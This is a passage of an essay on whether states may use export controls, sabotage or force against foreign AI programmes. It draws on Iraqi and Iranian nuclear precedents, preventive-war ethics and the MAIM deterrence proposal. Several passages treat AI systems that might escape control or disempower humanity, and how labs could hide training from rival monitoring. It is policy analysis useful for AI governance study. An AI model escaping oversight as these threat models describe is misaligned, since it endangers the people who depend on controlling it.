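This defence is weaker when the seller has a near-monopoly on goods the buyer cannot do without. Friedrich Hayek, a champion of free markets, thought that the owner of the only spring in an oasis could coerce people who had settled there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, but that a famous painter who charges too much for a portrait coerces nobody. AI chips fall between the two. Nvidia has about 80 per cent of the market for chips that train AI, according to the Cairo Review. But China also makes chips, although Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind, and no one dies for lack of a leading AI model. A seller is more like the painter if it withholds only the very large quantities of computing needed to train the most powerful systems, and lets hospitals and universities buy what they need. It becomes more like the owner of the spring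 as the ban comes closer to covering all useful AI.

### Making other countries join in

Export controls work badly if another country will sell instead, so the United States has also put pressure on its allies. Its rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build abroad with American technology. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make such equipment, to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

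The November rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from it or blacklist companies. This is coercion even by Drezner's narrow definition, because it combines a demand with a threat. Washington has therefore coerced Malaysia more plainly than it has coerced China, even though nobody has accused Malaysia of running a dangerous AI programme.

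Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives two more examples of what can happen to countries that depend on a dominant seller. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Under the draft, recipients could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The State Department would not comment and may never have sent the letter, but the wording could cover a safety agreement among Europe, Japan and South Korea.

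Third countries have some responsibility for what passes through their territory. If a data centre in Johor were training a system that might escape control, Malaysia's neighbours and Washington could fairly ask its government to look into it. It is much harder to see why Malaysia should bear costs so that American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones.

### The objection from global justice

The Cairo Review draws on three philosophers to argue that controls on AI infrastructure can be unjust to poorer countries. Aaron James holds that international trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. Laura Valentini objects to economic structures that coerce people and cannot be justified to them. Charles Beitz, one of Walzer's critics, thinks interdependent countries owe each other a fair share of the resources their common economy needs. On this view, computing power is becoming such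 a resource.

The objection has most force for countries that want AI for translation, medicine or public services and have no prospect of training a dangerous system. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most of the world would have faced limits because of a dispute between two powers. The objection has less force for China, which spends heavily on its AI industry and wants advanced AI partly for its army. The article also warns that claims of justice may be strict requirements rather than interests to weigh against security. That may be so, but people who could die because of somebody else's AI programme have claims of justice too. A fair rule would have to leave poorer countries with enough computing power for ordinary uses and restrict only what is needed for the most dangerous training.

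### An unsettled position in law

Székely finds the law unclear on whether export controls count as economic coercion and whether such coercion is forbidden. Governments' answers have tended to depend on whether they were the buyer or the supplier. When Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States in 1973 over its support for Israel, the American government read the UN's 1970 declaration as forbidding economic coercion, and American lawyers discussed whether their country could lawfully respond with force. Fifty years later, the United States restricts chip exports to China and calls its restrictions defensive.

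Székely prefers to read the Charter's ban on "force" as covering economic coercion, since Article 2(4) does not say "armed force". The drafting history counts against this reading, because the conference that wrote the Charter in 1945 rejected Brazil's proposal to add economic measures to the article. The wide reading would also be dangerous, because it would make it easier for a government to claim that it may answer a chip ban with missiles. Given the Nicaragua judgment, chip controls probably do not breach the general rules of international law.

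Export controls may still breach trade agreements. World Trade Organization rules forbid most export bans, with exceptions for essential security interests and for measures necessary to protect human life. China filed a complaint against the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation cannot review questions of national security. A government that blocked exports on AI safety grounds could also invoke the exception for protecting life, but it would then have to show some evidence that lives were at risk.

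### The two bills

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the first bill in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored it in the House. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop anyone in the United States from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passed three kinds of law. One would require the federal government to approve AI products before release, to ensure, among other things, that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". Another would protect jobs and share AI's profits with the American people. The third would bar new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or taking public subsidies, and would require them to have local approval and use union labour.

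The export clause uses the same list. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without "comparable" laws. The bill does not define "comparable". Probably no country has laws of all three kinds, so exports to close allies would stop immediately, along with exports to China.

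A foreign government would have good reason to object to parts of this list. The United States has an interest in how other countries approve AI products, because untested ones may endanger Americans wherever a company makes them, but it has no such interest in whether electricians in a Norwegian data centre are unionised. Labour law and profit-sharing are part of the economic system that the Nicaragua judges said each state may choose for itself, and Walzer would call them a people's own business. Refusing to sell would probably still be lawful, but the bill would be easier to defend as a safety measure if its export clause covered only the safety laws.

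Sanders introduced the second bill on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, says the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. As summarised, the bill would make export controls one tool among several, whereas the March bill would make them automatic.

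Both bills are a long way from becoming law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the second as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on far milder rules.

### Demanding rules that the United States has not adopted

The March bill would demand laws of other countries that the United States does not have itself. But it would also bar American companies from building new data centres until Congress passed those laws, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. If South Korea passed comparable laws first, it could import American chips while companies in Texas were still waiting to build.

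The bill would let existing American data centres keep running, and nothing in its text would stop a company from training a dangerous system in one of them. The United States has more of these centres than any other country. Countries with few could fairly complain that Americans had built their own and then made it harder for others to do the same. A limit on training in existing centres would address much of this complaint, as would an allowance for countries that are starting from very little.

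The September bill deals with the problem better, because the United States would give up superintelligence before asking others to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development in general within the United States, which is more than Washington would ask of other countries, according to the summary. An American negotiator could then ask China to accept a limit that already bound OpenAI and Anthropic, much as Australia could object to French fallout once it had accepted the 1963 treaty itself.

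The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence, because a foreign laboratory cannot obey a limit without knowing where it is. The one-page summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release, as reposted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. The first version might well include systems already on sale, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI now in use has the traits the bill would ban.

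An older trade dispute suggests how to frame such a demand. In the 1990s the United States barred shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles as American boats had to. In 1998 World Trade Organization judges ruled against the way the ban was applied, partly because the United States insisted on essentially the same rules as its own, and partly because it had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporting countries. The United States then began to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness" and opened talks with the countries it had neglected, and in 2001 the judges upheld the ban. Under a similar export rule for AI, the United States could judge whether another country's safeguards work as well as its own, whatever form they take, and offer to negotiate before cutting off supplies.

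### Threats and talks with China

The March bill cites two heads of AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. Export controls might help meet that condition, but only in countries that need American chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, China has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own chip industry. The bill would therefore put the most pressure on allies. It would also affect China, mainly through the rented computing China still uses, but any Chinese commitment would probably have to be negotiated.

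The talks between the two countries on AI safety continued despite the threat of sanctions over Moonshot and the November restrictions. In July 2026 analysts had feared that the sanctions threat would severely damage the talks. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, along with the hotline for AI accidents. Bessent, who had raised the possibility of sanctions, had worked on the hotline in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before. The bureau announced the November restrictions on the day Trump left for Asia. He met Xi in China later that week, and they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. On 20 November Trump announced that they would also set up "joint guardrails".

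Still, the two governments have agreed to very little. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough for the hotline, or what each side would have to tell the other. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the announcement of the guardrails gave no details of their content, timing or application. Nothing in what they have agreed obliges either country to stop or delay a training run.

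There is no good evidence that the threat helped. China had its own reasons to want a hotline, and has made no known concession over distillation. The threat may also have done harm that is hard to see. If American officials complain about stolen models in July, tighten the chip rules in November and propose safety measures in between, Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that the safety measures are another way of holding them back. Bessent encouraged that suspicion on 20 November by saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said hackers were using the models in cyberattacks, so they may well be dangerous. But China cannot agree to an American lead, whereas both countries could agree to test models before release.

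The talks have also weakened the pressure. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that four government agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department had not done so. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If the controls exist to prevent a catastrophe, officials should not relax them just to keep a summit friendly. They could justifiably relax them in return for safety commitments, but Washington has not publicly offered China that deal.

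Such an exchange would reward China for making its AI programme safer by giving it chips that could make the programme more powerful. China could accept the safety rules, receive the chips and then drop the rules, and the United States could not get the chips back. Renting avoids this problem, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. A government that cared mainly about safety might therefore prefer that Chinese laboratories rent American chips in Malaysia, under inspection, rather than own them in Shenzhen. The November rule treats renting mainly as a loophole to close, which makes sense if the purpose is to keep China behind.

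## Israeli and American strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

Export controls can slow a programme, but a determined government may still finish it. Israel and the United States have used sabotage, air strikes and, in 2026, a large war against nuclear programmes that had not yet produced a weapon. Supporters of force against a dangerous AI programme cite these attacks most often.

### Osirak, 1981

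In the 1970s France agreed to build a research reactor, Osirak, for Iraq at a site near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had started running, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs that it would drop on Israel. He said Israel had not waited because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

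Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Israel had not joined, and almost certainly had nuclear weapons already. Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspectors, but it imposed no sanctions.

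The United States voted for the resolution. Just Security quotes it as saying at the time that nothing showed Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state did not justify the use of force. In 2025 Iran's Mission to the United Nations cited the same resolution against the United States.

The raid may have made Iraq more dangerous. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, from Iraqi sources, that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no organised weapons programme when Israel bombed it. Saddam Hussein then secretly started one based on enriching uranium. Khidhir Hamza, a defector who was not always reliable, said its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that the programme was far larger than foreign intelligence agencies had suspected,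 and perhaps only a few years from producing a bomb.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that with a working reactor it might have had one. But Saddam's secret programme ended because he invaded Kuwait and lost the war, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. The raid probably moved Iraq from a programme that inspectors could visit to one that nobody was watching. Israel's 2007 raid on a secret reactor in Syria is a better example of success, since Syria never rebuilt it.

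### Sanctions and the 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States and the European Union added much heavier sanctions on Iran's oil and banks.

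In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years (a bomb needs about 90 per cent) and to accept much closer inspection. In return, the other governments lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over its nuclear programme.

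Sanctions probably helped, because they damaged Iran's economy and in 2013 Iranians elected a president who promised to get the sanctions lifted. But the United States also had to stop insisting that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Like France over nuclear testing, Iran accepted a limit that let it keep part of what it wanted.

Critics objected that the main limits would expire and that Iran could spend the money on missiles and armed groups abroad. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The UN sanctions returned in 2025, after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the deal.

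### Stuxnet

While the sanctions were tightening, a computer worm called Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and journalists traced it to the American and Israeli governments, which have never officially admitted responsibility.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time, probably because of the worm. Nobody died, and the plant was soon producing more enriched uranium than before. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, mostly without harming them. The Tallinn Manual, a manual on cyber operations written by legal experts for a NATO-linked centre, describes Stuxnet as a use of force. The experts agreed on that, but disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack,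 which would have allowed Iran to respond in self-defence.

Stuxnet was far easier to justify than an air raid, because it damaged only the centrifuges that caused the concern and killed no one. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme by perhaps a year or two, which was useful mainly because governments were negotiating at the same time.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaching its obligations, because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, attacking nuclear sites and killing senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the American government said that it had attacked only the nuclear programme and that peaceful measures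 were exhausted. The war lasted 12 days and killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. But according to Israel National News' *IAEA*, it apparently did little harm to the deeply buried store at Isfahan, where diplomats believed much of the enriched uranium was. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA thinks more than 200 kilograms are still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Nobody outside Iran knows for certain what happened to the rest.

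Inspectors should check such material every month, but Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since the attack. Iran said in February 2026 that normal inspections had become legally untenable. By then it had let inspectors into nearly every unbombed site at least once. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also deprived other governments of their most reliable information about it.

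### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, with the head of the IAEA advising on inspections. They reached no deal but agreed to keep talking. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within hours. This time the aims went well beyond the nuclear programme. The United States wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, and Trump urged Iranians to take over their government.

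HRANA, an independent Iranian human rights group, documented 3,636 deaths in Iran by 7 April, including 1,701 civilians, according to KSL's *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*. In June, Iran put the death toll at 3,519, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı*. The United States has reported 18 deaths among its forces.

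On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them schoolchildren. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible and that the attack was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the American forces had acted on intelligence about a commander at the site without properly checking it. Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose. The mission also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity when it crushed protests that winter. HRANA counts more than 7,000 dead in the crackdown.

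In June, American officials read journalists a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would suspend sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran's foreign minister says fighting resumed 15 days after that month's ceasefire agreement. The talks have since stalled. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will get rid of the uranium and stop enriching, but Iran refuses to send the uranium abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

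In early December 2026 the war continued without large-scale fighting. The US navy was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, until the United States met seven conditions. Trump told an interviewer that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, though he had not approved any, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'*. In September the IAEA's board had reported Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can block any action. In November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

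So far the 2015 agreement has a better record than the bombing. While it lasted, Iran had too little enriched uranium for one bomb, and inspectors knew where it was. After two wars Iran may still have enough for several bombs, and nobody can check. The bombing did destroy plants that the agreement had left standing. Iran could also have rebuilt its stock once the agreement's limits expired, but that expiry was still years away when Trump withdrew.

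### The Caroline test

Lawyers judge such attacks partly by a test that dates from a British raid on the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States, seized the boat, which had been supplying Canadian rebels, and set it on fire. At least one American died. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force it used was not excessive. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

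Pre-emption can pass Webster's test because it responds to an attack that is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border, though historians disagree about whether Egypt was going to strike. Prevention deals with a danger that may arise later, so there is still time to deliberate and usually other means are available. The strike on Osirak was preventive, since the reactor was not yet running. Article 51 of the UN Charter mentions only an armed attack that "occurs". Many lawyers still think the Charter allows pre-emption, but very few think it allows prevention.

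### The legal case for attacking Iran

The American government mostly avoided arguing that an Iranian attack was imminent. In a statement that appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department's legal adviser said that the United States was defending itself and Israel in an armed conflict that had begun years earlier. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, and militias it supported had attacked American troops more than 100 times. The adviser argued that the conflict had never ended, so the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent before it resumed fighting in February.

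Just Security calls the argument that the conflict was ongoing a red herring, because neither Israel nor the United States has shown that it suffered an armed attack that would justify the war. Accepting the argument would also mean that a state that has been bombed once could never rely on a pause in the fighting, since even eight months of ceasefire and several rounds of talks would not end the conflict. The Israeli law professor Yuval Shany points out in The Times of Israel's *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* that ceasefires were also in force with Hamas and Hezbollah, two armed groups that Iran supports. That weakens the claim that Israel was still fighting Iran through them.

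Most specialists who have written about the war think it was unlawful. Stanford FSI's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* describes this as the consensus among experts in international law. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) concludes that the June 2025 strikes were unlawful because Iran was not attacking Israel or about to. The US director of national intelligence testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned a year later, saying that Iran posed no imminent threat.

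Governments have been less critical than lawyers. Australia's prime minister supported the 2026 strikes, and Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate without saying whether the attack was lawful. The Security Council condemned Iran's later attacks on Gulf states. According to the Better World Campaign, Russia and China abstained because the resolution ignored the earlier strikes on Iran.

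In a footnote to its statement, the State Department argues that the last effective chance to defend a population from nuclear attack may come before the hostile state has a weapon at all. A government that feared an uncontrollable AI system could make this argument for preventive action in almost the same words. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan objects that this reasoning has no limit, because it would let any powerful state attack a neighbour that might one day become dangerous.

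### Prevention against rogue states, or with permission

Luban wanted to allow more humanitarian wars than Walzer, but he is stricter about preventive ones. In a 2004 essay he argues that a general right to preventive war would make war far too common, because rival states always have some reason to fear each other and each would know that the other might strike first. He makes an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by four traits: militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do serious harm. When a state has all four, he thinks an attack by that state can be probable enough to treat as if it were imminent.

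Iran's government fits much of this description, as Saddam's did, but a state that fits it can still be open to a deal. The exception depends on hostility, so, like Walzer's rules, it would not cover a peaceful country with a reckless AI company.

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, also writing in 2004, would allow preventive force against a grave risk of massive human rights violations, provided the government using it followed a set procedure. It would first have to make its case to the Security Council and agree that an impartial body would examine the results afterwards. If that body found the attack unjustified, the attacker would pay for the damage. If it found the attack justified, Council members who had opposed it would have to help with the costs. A government that the Council turned down could go to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules.

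Their proposal would discourage exaggeration, because a government that expected to pay for its mistakes would check its intelligence more carefully. Powerful states have shown no interest in it, probably for that reason. It would also work less well for AI than for weapons. Inspectors can search a defeated country for bombs, but if a raid destroyed a half-trained AI system, they might never learn whether the finished system would have escaped.

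### Whether a target that has attacked nobody is liable

The main moral objection to prevention is that people keep their right not to be attacked until they do something to lose it. The philosopher David Rodin explains this view in Gildea's *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence*, a podcast interview. He uses the example of the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders that clairvoyants have foreseen. Rodin thinks that even if the predictions were never wrong, it would be unjust to use force against somebody who had not yet formed a bad intention or taken any step towards the crime.

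But Rodin does not think an attack must be imminent. Suppose somebody pulls the lever on a machine that will kill you in a year, and you can stop it only by acting now. You may use force today, because that person has already set the wrong in motion.

Enriching uranium falls between these examples. It is a step towards a bomb, but Iran could have stopped there, and even building a bomb is not the same as using it. A laboratory that has begun to train a system it cannot control looks more like someone who has pulled the lever, because the harm might follow without any further decision. Unlike that person, the laboratory thinks the system is safe. If it has ignored good evidence of the danger, its leaders may still be liable to some force. The cleaners and security guards in the building are not liable, and neither are children in a school that the attackers mistake for a target.

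### Certainty and imminence

Some philosophers think the certainty of an attack matters more than how soon it will come. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, compares a 5 per cent chance that a neighbour will attack in three days with a 95 per cent chance that it will attack in ten years, when only a strike today can stop the later attack. He finds force easier to justify against the distant but likely attack, and so redefines pre-emption as force against a nearly certain threat. He does not think this helps governments that want preventive wars, because he defines those wars as responses to uncertain threats, which do not justify force.

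The second example works only because it assumes that nothing done in the next ten years could help. Real governments almost never know this. In ten years a dictator may die, governments may sign a treaty, or the threatened country may build better defences. Imminence is a useful test because it shows that such alternatives have run out.

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, accepts preventive war in rare cases. An unjustified attack that threatens the nation's existence must be coming, and waiting must seriously increase the danger. The government must also have strong, objective grounds for believing all of this. Dipert expects better surveillance to make such knowledge more common. *Risking aggression* argues instead that preventive war is disproportionate and that countries have to accept some risk of attack for the sake of peace.

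Proportionality is hard to satisfy, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill a million people, and the 2026 war reduced its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The war would then have saved 1,000 lives on average, fewer than the 1,701 civilians it had killed by early April. A large enough reduction would reverse the result. But the war may have increased the danger, if Iran's new leaders have concluded that only a bomb can protect them.

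### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government was confident in intelligence that proved badly wrong. Its intelligence agencies reported in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush defended the war as a way to confront the danger before it reached American cities. His lawyers argued instead that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire.

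The main evidence was wrong. Most of the agencies thought that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges, although experts at the US Energy Department said, correctly, that the tubes suited rockets better. Documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. An informant known as Curveball had made up his account of mobile laboratories for making germs. Inspectors were back in Iraq from November 2002, and the head of the IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began 13 days later. By the end of 2011 the Iraq Body Count project had recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence.

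Officials had some reason to believe in the threat. Saddam had hidden weapons before, and had let Iran believe that he might still have some. The agencies had also badly underestimated his nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake, so they treated the lack of evidence as a sign that he was hiding things well. A government that feared a secretive AI laboratory could easily reason the same way, since a laboratory hiding a dangerous system might look the same from outside as one with nothing to hide.

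The inspectors in Iraq were right in 2003, and a few more months of inspections would have done little harm. A government that says it has run out of time should have to explain what would be lost by letting inspectors continue. In 1981 Begin at least had a reason not to wait, because Iraq's reactor was about to start.

### Uranium and chips

Like enrichment plants, the largest AI computing centres are expensive, need a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, so an air force could find and destroy one. But Iraq's engineers still had their knowledge after the bombing, and Iran still had much of its uranium. An AI programme could recover even more easily, because its staff can copy a model's weights to another site before an attack. The attack would also give the government good reason to rebuild in secret.

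Highly enriched uranium is much easier to control than chips, because it has few civilian uses and inspectors can weigh it. An inspector who counted chips would still not know what the chips were training. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, so a strike on a computing centre could cut off services that many people depend on, even if it killed nobody in the building.

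There is also no dispute about what a nuclear bomb does. Governments disagreed about whether Iraq and Iran were building one and what they would do with it, and a spy or an inspector might have found the answer. With superintelligence, experts disagree about whether the finished system would be dangerous. Stolen documents might show what a laboratory was planning, but they would not settle that disagreement.

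Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI programmes, have many. Some proposals for controlling AI include the option of striking data centres, but a strike on either country could provoke nuclear retaliation and so cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

A government can usually control its own nuclear bombs, and fear of retaliation may keep it from using them. This was a good reason to delay action against Iran, but it would not apply if a laboratory were about to lose control of an AI system, because threats cannot deter a system that is indifferent to retaliation. In that respect, the case for acting early is stronger for AI than it was for Iran.

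But the danger to the developer also makes persuasion more promising. Iran's leaders could understand what a bomb does and still believe that having one would make them safer, whereas a government convinced that its own AI system would escape would have no reason to finish it. Countries with good evidence of such a danger should therefore show it to that government first, even if this reveals how they got it.

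## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) published a plan for avoiding a war over superintelligence. Under the plan, rival powers would threaten to disable any AI project that one of them was using to seek lasting dominance over the others. The three men called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

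MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state following MAIM would instead wreck its rival's project before the rival could finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most lawyers would call it prevention. The comparison is also not encouraging, because the bombing in Iran left inspectors unable to find out how much uranium remained.

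The threats form a ladder. A government would start with the mildest, so that its rival had a chance to stop:

- covert sabotage of the project
- open cyberattacks on it
- missiles or bombs aimed at its data centres and power supply
- wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that powerful states will use threats of sabotage to deter each other anyway. They also recommend this, provided that governments make their threats clear and agree on ways to check what the other side is doing. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

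In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reconstructs the prediction from three premises and gives his own probability for each. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, though the logic would be the same with the roles reversed.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
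2. If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI down in this way. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down. Not every such confrontation would become a nuclear war, but 17 per cent is a high risk of confrontation for a plan meant to keep the peace.

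Delaney says that whether states should follow MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without the extra time, and whether a future shared with China is better or worse than one the United States dominates. Somebody could accept a serious risk of war to stop an unrestricted race if they thought the race would probably kill everyone, but not if they thought the technology was fairly safe.

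### The main criticisms and the replies

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a rival might therefore never find an obvious moment to act. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis adds that a model good at general programming will also be good at AI research, so a government cannot easily forbid one skill and allow the other.

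Hendrycks and Khoja reply that at least one red line is usable. They call it an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

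A laboratory could still cross the red line without anybody noticing. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the automation of AI research is arguably already in its early stages, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. If companies hand over the rest of the work gradually, there may be no single day on which research becomes fully autonomous. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see.

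Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress. A state could hide a data centre or spread its training over many sites, and even a spy who found the building might not know how capable the system inside was. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. But as MIRI points out in its essay, a government cannot credibly threaten to act at a red line it cannot monitor, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat.

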